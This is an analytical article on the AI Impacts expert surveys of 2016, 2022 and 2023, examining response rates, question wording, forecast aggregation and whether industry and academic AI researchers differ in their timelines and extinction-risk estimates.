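# Industry and academic researchers in the AI Impacts expert surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

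## Whom did the three surveys ask, and what did they ask them?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which people who publish AI research estimate when machines will outperform human workers, and how good or bad the consequences will be for humanity. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, leads the series. Her team has published results from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. She ran the survey again in 2024, but as of October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) still listed those results as forthcoming.

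The published results show almost no difference between industry and academia on the risk of human extinction. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% among both researchers in companies and researchers in universities. But the papers contain very little about affiliation, and they don't give separate forecasts from each group of when advanced AI will arrive. How much we can conclude from the matching medians depends on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

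### Invitations and responses

For each survey, the team picked leading publication venues, collected the names of everyone who had published there in one recent year, and emailed those whose addresses it could find. In 2016 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team contacted 1,634 people who had published at either conference in 2015 and received 352 responses, a rate of 21%.

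The 2022 survey drew on researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. Another research team wanted to survey the same people, so the organisers split them between the two projects at random. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that about 4,271 researchers were contacted and 738 responded, or 17%. Some responses were partial, and 536 people finished the questionnaire.

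For 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research, bringing the total to six venues. It also stopped sharing the pool of researchers with anyone else. It found addresses for 20,066 of the people who had published at the six venues in 2022, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The team received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, and this time 95% of respondents finished the survey. A preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), also covers the 2022 survey.

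Respondents in 2023 received $50 or an equivalent reward for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team first offered payment to one pilot group of 1,003 authors but not to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Most people invited in 2022 had also been offered money, usually $50 by the final round.

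A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a mailing of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, with about 10% expected when more than 20,000 people were invited. It matters more whether the people who answered think like those who did not. The team tried to limit any such difference by keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, although it linked to earlier surveys, from which recipients could have learned that risk was a subject.

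The 2023 survey recruited from three times as many venues as the 2022 survey, but this seems not to have made the two incomparable. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their forecasts for human-level AI differed from those of the other participants by about three months.

The surveys selected people by authorship, regardless of employer. Most machine learning research appears at conferences, and company and university researchers submit papers to the same ones, so a list of authors includes both. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry. These shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people hold posts in both. Selecting by authorship misses company staff who build AI systems without publishing, and in 2023 invited industry researchers took part less often than invited academics.

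### Two definitions of human-level AI

The main timing question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted. The definition includes physical work, and a machine that performed surgery as well as a human surgeon but cost more would not meet it.

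A smaller random group received a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. FAOL arrives when machines could do the work of any occupation better and at lower cost than people. In 2023 the team had 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

In all three surveys, the FAOL date falls more than sixty years after the HLMI date, even though the two ideas are nearly the same. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. People in the FAOL group first estimated when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, which may have made them think of jobs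 that are hard to automate. Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, had circulated far more widely in public discussion than the FAOL date, and he argued for merging them. His combined estimate from the 2023 data, which also uses a different averaging method, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

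### How respondents gave dates, and how the team averaged them

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team collected them in two formats, assigned at random:

- In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents wrote down how many years would pass before the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%.
- In the fixed-years format, they wrote down the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Other timing questions used 50 years in place of 40. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier run, and the team kept it for consistency.)

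Respondents forecast HLMI sooner in the fixed-probabilities format than in the fixed-years format, although a perfectly consistent forecaster would express the same beliefs in both. In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median person in the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. The median person in the fixed-years group gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. After the curve fitting described below, the two groups' forecasts were 17 and 34 years. Wording alone produced this 17-year gap, which is larger than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between 2022 and 2023. That move still looks real, because even the fixed-years forecast in 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Nobody has established which format yields better predictions, so the team averages over both.

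Three points do not make a full forecast. To get one, the team fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves, often used for waiting times, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that HLMI has arrived within $t$ years. The fitting procedure picks the curve with the smallest total squared error over the respondent's three pairs:

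$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(p_i - F(t_i)\right)^2$$

The team then takes all $N$ fitted curves and averages their heights at each year:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j(t)$$

If one respondent's curve is at 80% in 2050 and another's is at 10%, the average for 2050 is 45%. The averaged curve is called the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year it crosses 50%. That year may differ from the one a typical respondent would name.

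Adamczewski found two faults in the fitting. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points, and squared error penalizes errors near 0% and 100% too lightly. For one respondent who put the chance at 90% after 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He tried more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, and the aggregate hardly changed. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean has a larger effect, with the aggregate reaching low probabilities later and high ones sooner, but he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. The curve fitting is a minor problem compared with the effects of wording.

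### The questions about outcomes and extinction

The team asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (with the example "human extinction"). All participants received this question in 2022 and 2023, and 559 answered it in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

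An example is not a definition, and a respondent could have had some lesser disaster in mind. So in 2022 AI Impacts added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". By 2023 there were three versions, and each respondent received one of them at random:

- the probability that future AI advances cause such an outcome (1,321 answers);
- the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems causes it (661 answers);
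- the probability that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years (655 answers).

The 2022 survey included only the general version and the loss-of-control version, which received 149 and 162 answers. AI Impacts reports that about 95% of the 2023 respondents answered one version or another, although the small counts for individual versions have led some readers to think that most participants skipped the subject.

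Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than AI causing extinction in general. Yet its median was 10% in both years, against 5% for the general version. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this might be due to chance, or to the known tendency to find a specific story more believable than the broader claim that contains it. Chance was a plausible explanation with about 150 people in each group, but it is less plausible now that much larger groups have repeated the pattern, with 2023 means of 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for the general version.

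None of the versions separates literal extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for extinction itself, and that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other risks when they had the chance. Labeling these results "extinction risk" is therefore convenient but slightly misleading.

### Overall results

A dash marks a question that a run did not include.

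| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, median | – | 5% | 5% |
| The same through loss of control, median | – | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 100 years, median | – | – | 5% |

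The dates record what researchers believed when they answered. (AI Impacts first gave the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059; the later paper gives 2060.) Expectations have since risen on some measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over the nine months to spring 2026, its expert panel raised its forecast of how much impact AI will have by 2040. But the panel's median year for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, an easier target than HLMI, was still 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century.

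*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) explains that the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome is the middle respondent's estimate. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero and 48% put it at 10% or more.

The median also stayed at 5% while the answers above and below it changed. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, which helped raise the mean. By 2023 the share who gave it at least a 10% chance had dropped to 38%, and the mean was back at 9%. Two groups of researchers could likewise have the same median of 5% but differ considerably in how many of their members are seriously worried.

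## How well do the surveys represent industry researchers?

Industry researchers invited to take the 2023 survey were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee. How many industry researchers took part in the surveys is less clear, because the team's papers give the split between industry and academia for only one of the three.

### Who counts as an industry researcher

In the 2016 survey, 21% of respondents worked in industry. Grace and colleagues collected demographic details on 406 respondents from public pages such as academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar, and the 21% figure seems to come from that search. Elsewhere the paper reports 352 responses and does not explain the difference, so the industry group could be anywhere from about 74 to 85 people.

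The journal paper by Grace and colleagues gives no count or share by affiliation for 2022 or 2023, and neither does AI Impacts' web page about the 2023 survey. The team has put the anonymized responses and the questionnaire online, so an outside analyst could count responses by affiliation if the data still include it.

The 2023 questionnaire ended with demographic questions, and the team separately looked up a sample of 369 respondents online. Grace and colleagues do not say which source they used for their results by affiliation. Their breakdown of HLMI forecasts by region of undergraduate study covers 1,609 people, but the breakdown by citation count covers only 229. About 62% of all respondents gave a usable HLMI forecast, and 62% of 369 is about 229, so the team probably knew citation counts only for the people it had looked up. The industry results are based on dozens of people if affiliation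 also came from the lookup, but could be based on several hundred if it came from the questionnaire.

The papers give no rule for classifying people who work in both academia and industry. Such people are common in machine learning, where professors take part-time posts at companies and PhD students do summer internships there. Depending on the rule, a student with an internship could count as academic, industry or both.

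The papers do not define "industry". The word seems to cover any company, so a researcher at a bank or a small medical imaging firm would count the same as someone who trains the most advanced AI models. Grace and colleagues name OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that aim to build human-level or transformative AI, but they report no separate results for those companies' staff. The published results therefore don't show what researchers at the leading AI labs think. It is also unclear how the team classified people at government laboratories and non-profits.

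### The 2023 check on who responded

The 2023 survey team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see whether the two groups were similar. It used public data to make a best guess at each person's gender, region, PhD start year, citation count and affiliation.

The largest difference was by affiliation. The figure for industry researchers was 61%, where 100% would mean no difference, compared with 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

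Grace and colleagues report no evidence of strong participation bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who do not. They note that women were only around one in ten of those sampled, which limits how much their absence could change the overall results. Industry researchers are probably too large a group for that argument to apply, if their share is anything like the 21% of 2016. For them, the conclusion depends on company and university researchers holding similar views, and the check collected no opinions from non-respondents.

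The 61% figure is uncertain, though a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the team misclassified respondents and non-respondents equally often, the mistakes would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are, and the real gap would be wider. The figure is also subject to sampling error, and the papers give no range for it. If 20% of the 369 respondents worked in industry, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 77%.

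The team began with a list of about 21,800 authors but could not reach roughly 3,300 of them for lack of a working address. It has not reported how many of those 3,300 worked in industry.

Grace and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2016, but their published table leaves out affiliation. It shows that respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents (about 2,740 versus 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 versus 11.1). It is unknown whether industry researchers were already less likely to respond in 2016.

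### Two wordings of the 61% figure

In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that people in industry were "61% as likely to respond as the base rate", meaning the response rate of everyone contacted. In the October 2025 journal version, they wrote instead that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They reworded the figure for women in the same way, but not the figures for citations and Asia. The change looks like a correction, although they do not mention one in the journal version.

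Neither version prints the underlying shares, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose that 20% of respondents worked in industry, close to the 2016 share, that everyone else worked in academia, and that 15% of the people contacted responded. Under the journal wording, industry's share of non-respondents is 0.20 / 0.61, or about 33%. Its share of everyone contacted is then:

$$0.15 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.33 \approx 0.31$$

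Out of every 1,000 people contacted, about 310 work in industry and 690 in academia. Of these, 150 respond, 30 from industry and 120 from academia, so the response rates are about 10% for industry and 17% for academia.

Under the preprint wording, the response rate among industry researchers is 61% of 15%, or about 9%, and they make up 0.20 / 0.61, or about 33%, of everyone contacted.

| Hypothetical: industry is 20% of respondents | Journal wording | Preprint wording |
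|---|---|---|
| Industry share of non-respondents | 33% | 35% |
| Industry share of everyone contacted | 31% | 33% |
| Response rate in industry | 10% | 9% |
| Response rate in academia | 17% | 18% |

The wording makes little difference because 85% of the people contacted didn't respond, so comparing respondents with non-respondents is nearly the same as comparing them with everyone contacted. The industry response rate also doesn't depend on the assumed 20%. Under the journal wording, industry researchers were about 65% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, whatever industry's share of respondents, which again gives a rate of about 10%.

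### Were worried researchers more likely to take part?

A low response rate in industry would matter less if the industry researchers who answered had similar views to those who did not. Critics of the survey doubt that respondents in general share the views of non-respondents.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers raised concerns about an alarmist slant. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he said took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard.

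Dietterich's reason relates to his views on risk, and if many sceptics refused for the same reason, the survey's estimates would be too high. Mitchell works in industry, and her reason had nothing to do with risk. Refusals like hers would shrink the industry group without necessarily changing its average opinion. Her suspicion about junior people fits the lower participation of highly cited researchers, but seniority had little effect on the answers. AI Impacts reports that 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

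Commenters had a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results. One of them, lilly, argued that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and thought that respondents probably earned less than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. Another replied that opinion was unlikely to affect participation much more than employer or seniority did, and estimated those effects at a factor of about 1.5. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, and 40% of respondents were worried, the true figure would be about 30%. In the hypothetical example above, academics were about 1.8 times as likely to respond as industry researchers. An opinion effect of that size would put the true figure at about 27%, which is noticeably lower than 40% but would still mean that many researchers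 were worried.

The organisers have replied to this criticism at length, most fully in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Much of the reply concerns respondents as a whole, and only some of it is relevant to the industry researchers who did not take part.

The vague invitation made it harder for anyone to accept or decline because of their views on extinction. Some people could still look at the questions before deciding whether to take part, as Dietterich did. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

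Payment gave people with no particular interest in the subject a reason to take part, which should reduce the effect of opinion on who responded. But $50 probably matters less to a well-paid company researcher than to a PhD student, so payment may have tilted the sample further towards academia. The commenter who defended the survey on the forum conceded this. Offering more might not help. One of the organisers wrote in the same thread that the team had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The team has not reported whether payment changed the mix of affiliations in its 2023 pilot.

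The organisers also point out that 95% of respondents finished the 2023 survey, so few people can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents dropped out early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, and the median answer would still be 5%. This is good evidence about people who started the survey, but we learn little from it about company researchers who never opened the email.

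The 2022 results have less protection against bias from people dropping out, because only 73% finished the survey. Of the 738 respondents, 179 did not answer the question about long-run outcomes. If all 179 were less worried than the people who answered, the true median would be at about the 34th percentile of the recorded answers. A quarter of those answers were zero, so the true median could be below 5%. That is an extreme assumption, and people may have left for reasons unrelated to risk.

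The organisers' best evidence is that respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, so an excess of people devoted to AI safety cannot explain the overall median. However, AI Impacts does not break this result down by employer. Company researchers might ignore the survey because they lack time or are reluctant to comment on a risk connected with their employer's products, and neither reason depends on how much they have thought about the subject.

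AI Impacts adds that industry researchers were probably more likely than academics to recognise the organisers' names. If recognition had drawn in worried people and raised the results, academics should have given lower estimates, but their median was also 5%. This supports the overall median, but it relies on the academics who answered and does not show what the missing industry researchers believe.

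A more direct test would be to offer a random group of industry authors much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents held different views. AI Impacts suggests using larger payments to estimate the bias, though not specifically for industry. The team has not published such a test. About nine in ten of the industry researchers it contacted in 2023 did not respond.

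## Did industry and academic respondents give different answers?

The 2023 paper compares industry and academic respondents only in one sentence about extinction and two rows of a table about the long-run effects of HLMI. The two groups' medians are nearly identical in both places. When AI Impacts announced the results, it listed "Do people from academia and industry have different views?" among the further questions covered in the full paper.

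### Extinction

On the extinction questions, industry researchers and academics both had a median of 5%. Grace and colleagues don't report the mean or the spread for either group, or which of the three versions of the question they used. They probably didn't use the loss-of-control version alone, because its overall median was 10%, and two groups with medians of 5% cannot have a combined median of 10%.

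The extinction questions showed no difference between industry and academia, but they did show differences between other groups. The median answer was 10% among people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

How much we can learn from the matching medians of 5% depends on the number of industry respondents, which is unpublished. Suppose a fifth of respondents worked in industry, and the team knew affiliation only for the 369 people it looked up online. About 175 of those people would then have received the general version of the question, 35 of them from industry. Of all respondents who received that version, 47% answered 10% or more. Even if industry researchers held the same views as everyone else, a random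 sample of 35 would have a median of 10% or more about a third of the time, so the match at 5% is partly luck.

A comparison of means would have the same problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference needs to be about

$$\Delta \approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the general version. With 35 industry researchers and 140 academics, the means would have to differ by about 12 points, which is large next to an overall mean of 16%. If affiliation came from the questionnaire instead, the groups could be as large as 264 and 1,057, and a difference of about 4 points would be enough.

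### What equal medians can hide

A median of 5% says nothing about how far above or below 5% the other answers were. Many people choose 5% as a round number for a small but real risk, and when answers bunch like this, two very different groups can have the same median. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each group:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 people | 15 people |
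| 5% | 40 people | 40 people |
| 20% | 10 people | 25 people |
| 50% | 5 people | 20 people |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 7% | 17% |
| **Share above 10%** | 15% | 45% |

Three times as many people in Group B are seriously worried, and the medians give no hint of it.

The survey's own results show a milder form of the problem. The general and 100-year versions of the extinction question both had a median of 5%, but 47% of respondents answered at least 10% to the general version and 41% did to the 100-year version. The loss-of-control version had a median of 10%, twice that of the general version, even though the share answering at least 10% was only four points higher, at 51%.

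Grace and colleagues argue that the similar answers across questions, across regions, and between industry and academia appear to be "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Among respondents, the medians support this, since at least half of each group put the chance at 5% or more. The medians don't show that the same share of each group considers the risk high. In the 2023 survey as a whole, one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, but the team has not published that share by affiliation.

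The equal medians do settle one question about the low participation of industry researchers. Giving the industry answers more weight, to make up for the missing people, would leave the overall median at 5%. Let $F_I(x)$ be the share of industry respondents who answered $x$ or less, $F_A(x)$ the same share for academics, and $w$ the weight on industry. The share for the two groups together is

$$F(x) = w\,F_I(x) + (1-w)\,F_A(x)$$

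The median of each group is 5%, so $F_I$ and $F_A$ are both at least one half at $x = 5\%$, and so is their weighted average for any $w$. The same is true of the share who answered 5% or more.

Other statistics would change, but probably not by much. Suppose 35% of industry respondents and 50% of academics, a 15-point gap, gave extinction at least a 10% chance. If industry made up 20% of the sample, the overall share would be 47%, which matches the real result for the general version. Raising industry's weight to 31%, its share of everyone contacted in the earlier hypothetical example, would lower the overall share by less than two points, to about 45%.

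However, reweighting cannot correct for respondents who are unrepresentative of their group. It counts each industry respondent more heavily, on the assumption that they share the views of the industry researchers who did not respond. If most of those nonrespondents thought the risk was negligible, the reweighted figure would be as wrong as the original.

### Long-run effects of HLMI

Grace and colleagues report these median probabilities for the five possible long-run effects of HLMI:

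| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is the middle answer for one outcome, and a different person may be in the middle each time.)

Industry researchers were slightly more optimistic than academics, giving higher probabilities to the two good outcomes and the same probabilities to the others. The difference is small, and the table includes no significance test. The industry median of 12.75% falls between 10% and 15%, the round numbers that people would normally choose, so slightly different answers from a few people might have moved it to either one.

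Where respondents studied could explain some of the difference. In the same table, respondents who had studied in Asia had medians of 15% for an extremely good outcome and 30% for an on balance good one, while the medians for North America were identical to those for academia. If a larger share of industry respondents than academic respondents had studied in Asia, industry would look more optimistic even if employer made no difference. Grace and colleagues do not break the answers down by region and affiliation together.

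Industry and academic respondents had the same median, 5%, for both extinction and an extremely bad outcome. The match on an extremely bad outcome is weaker evidence of agreement, because all seven groups in the table, divided by affiliation, region and amount of thought, have a median of 5% for it. These groups include people who had studied in Asia, whose median for extinction was twice the North American one.

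Elsewhere in the paper, Grace and colleagues report checking whether demographic factors correlated with beliefs about when HLMI will arrive or how it will turn out. Most showed no statistically significant association. They name two exceptions: women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner. They had also collected data on affiliation, so it presumably had no significant association either, but they do not say so directly or report a test result for it.

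### An error in a neighbouring table

Another table in the same appendix seems to contain a mistake. It divides people by how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In it, 71% of the 1,113 people who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The median for that group would then have to be above 10%, but the table with the affiliation results lists a median of 5% for people who had "thought more".

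That table does not define "thought more", so the two groups may not be the same. But the 71% also conflicts with the overall results. In the whole survey, 38% of 2,704 people, or about 1,030, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The 71% would account for about 790 of them. Another 210 or so would come from the 621 people who had given the subject little thought, 34% of whom gave such an answer. That leaves about 30 from the roughly 970 people who had given it a moderate amount of thought, or 3%. It is hard to believe that this middle group was so much less worried than the groups on either side of it.

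A likely explanation is that two numbers were swapped. The table gives 41% as the share of the high-thought group who put more than a 10% chance on an extremely *good* outcome. If the 41% belongs to the extremely bad outcome and the 71% to the extremely good one, the middle group's share for the bad outcome is about 37%, between the low-thought group's 34% and the high-thought group's 41%. The medians in the other table then fit too, if "greater than 10%" means "at least 10%". People who had thought more about the subject would still be more worried than people who had thought less, but by 7 points instead of 37.

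This does not affect the affiliation results, which pass a simple check. If nearly everyone belongs to one of the two groups, the overall median for each outcome should lie between the industry and academic medians. AI Impacts lists overall medians of 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which are identical to the academic ones, as we would expect if academics were most of the sample. Still, both the preprint and the journal version contain the conflicting tables, so anyone who wants to rely on small differences between the industry and academic figures should first recompute those figures from the raw data.

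### When HLMI will arrive

Grace and colleagues plot the 2023 forecasts for HLMI by region of undergraduate study, time in the field and number of citations. They do not plot them by affiliation or give a forecast date for either industry or academia.

They found no significant effect of citations or time in the field, but these comparisons involve only 229 and 208 people, each divided into four groups of 36 to 65. A comparison by affiliation would be about as imprecise if it used the same people. Forecasts of HLMI vary widely from person to person. In the fixed-probabilities answers that Adamczewski tabulates, 15% of people put a 50% chance of HLMI at most 7 years away, and another 15% put it at least 50 years away.

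The formula above can be used to estimate roughly how large a difference such a comparison could miss. Because the answers are so skewed, the estimate uses the logarithm of the number of years, which has a standard deviation of about 0.95. Suppose that 46 of the 229 people worked in industry and that everyone answered in the same format. The comparison would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group's typical forecast were about 1.5 times as long as the other's, for example 31 years instead of 20. It would miss a difference between 20 and 25 years about 70% of the time.

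The regional gap was clear. In 2023, the 624 people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the 985 who had studied elsewhere. The gap between Asia and North America in 2016 was much wider. Grace and colleagues reported that 68 people who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while 64 who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The figures from the two surveys are not directly comparable, because the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions combined.

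The size of the 2016 gap also depended on the question. Two groups can agree about near-term developments but disagree widely about more distant ones. For example, respondents from Asia and North America differed by less than half a year on when machines could replace truck drivers, by about 10 years on surgeons and by 64 years on full automation of labor.

In 2023, people who had studied in Asia and people who had studied in North America gave an extremely bad outcome the same median probability but expected HLMI at different times. Industry researchers and academics could likewise give extinction the same median probability but have quite different timelines.

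### Earlier surveys and reanalyses

Only the 2023 survey provides evidence that industry and academia agree. In 2016 the team knew where respondents worked, but its published tables do not split any answers by affiliation. The team also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of several factors at once, to explain when people expected HLMI. The model included gender, citations, seniority, question format and region, but not affiliation. Region had by far the clearest effect. People who had studied in North America expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long as people who had studied in Asia did. For 2022, AI Impacts reports results only for all respondents together.

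Outside analysts could fill some of these gaps if the public data include affiliation. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Adamczewski had released the code for his analysis so that anyone can run their own. He studied how best to combine and present all respondents' forecasts, and no published reanalysis appears to compare industry with academia.

His recommendation to always show the range of individual answers next to the combined forecast would be especially useful for such a comparison. When he merged the HLMI and FAOL questions, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. If industry researchers and academics each disagree among themselves that much, we could infer little about any particular researcher's view from a gap of a few years between the two groups.

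An analyst would also have to make sure the two question formats were equally common in both groups. If 60% of industry researchers but only 50% of academics had received the fixed-years format by chance, the 17-year gap between the formats would make industry's forecast look nearly two years later even if both groups held the same views.

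## Do other surveys find a gap between industry and academia?

No other survey appears to have compared industry and academic researchers on the probability of extinction. Several have compared them on related questions, such as when human-level AI will arrive and which risks are most worrying, and found mostly small differences. Interviews from 2025 did find a clear divide between academics and staff at a handful of leading AI companies.

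### When human-level AI will arrive

The survey most like ESPAI took place in 2019, and two of its authors had also worked on the 2016 ESPAI. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report contacting all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and receiving 524 responses (20%). They also wrote to the 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, and 84 replied. The workplace comparison uses only the newly contacted authors, 289 of whom gave usable forecasts.

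The team looked up where each person worked and ran regressions to see which characteristics went with earlier or later forecasts. Academics gave timelines 9% longer than other respondents in one model, and 19% longer in a fuller model that also allowed for region and question format. Neither difference was statistically significant. The models predict the logarithm of the number of years, so a coefficient of $b$ means multiplying the forecast by $e^b$. In the fuller model the coefficient for academics is 0.176, with a standard error of 0.177, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

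$$e^{0.176 \pm 1.96 \times 0.177} \approx 0.84 \text{ to } 1.69$$

If industry researchers expected human-level AI in 30 years, the best estimate for similar academics would be 36 years, but anything from 25 to 51 years would fit the data. The survey makes a twofold gap unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gap of ten years.

Region again had a larger effect than workplace. People who had studied in Asia gave timelines nearly 40% shorter than people who had studied in North America. Zhang and colleagues report 49%, apparently because they read a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. They warn that even the regional difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested.

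They also changed the definition of HLMI to machines that perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. ESPAI's definition covers every task and also requires machines to do them more cheaply. Their target is easier to meet, so their forecast of a 50% chance by 2060 is not directly comparable with ESPAI's dates.

The comparison between workplaces is still fair, since all 289 respondents were asked about the same target. But the result may not hold for ESPAI's harder target. Industry and academia could agree about the first 90% of tasks and disagree about the rest, much as the regional gap in 2016 widened for more distant milestones.

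The Forecasting Research Institute has compared industry with other groups in a very different sample. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. The institute chose them because policymakers would be likely to consult them, whereas ESPAI's organizers write to everyone on their lists of authors.

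The report sorts the experts into computer science, economics, industry and policy. It found that differences between these groups were "small and rarely statistically significant" across the first three surveys, which covered AI progress, scientific discovery and social impact. The questions included how much of Americans' working time AI will assist and how well AI will do on hard mathematics problems.

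This is evidence against a large gap in expectations about AI progress, at least among prominent people. It is weaker evidence about industry and academia as such, because computer science is a field, not a type of employer. The groups are also fairly small. If the 339 experts were evenly divided, each group would have about 85 people, and comparing two groups on one question could reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.4 standard deviations. Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

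Murphy and colleagues did find a gap between the panel and the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average panellist gave the scenario closest to those predictions only a 23% chance. The industry group's forecasts were much like everyone else's, so company leaders' public statements in 2025 were a poor guide to what industry experts in general believed.

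### Which industry researchers don't respond

The 2019 survey helps explain the low participation of industry researchers in 2023. Zhang and colleagues compared the workplaces of their respondents with those of 446 randomly chosen non-respondents. A person could count as both academic and industry.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
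| Do not work in academia | 20% | 32% |

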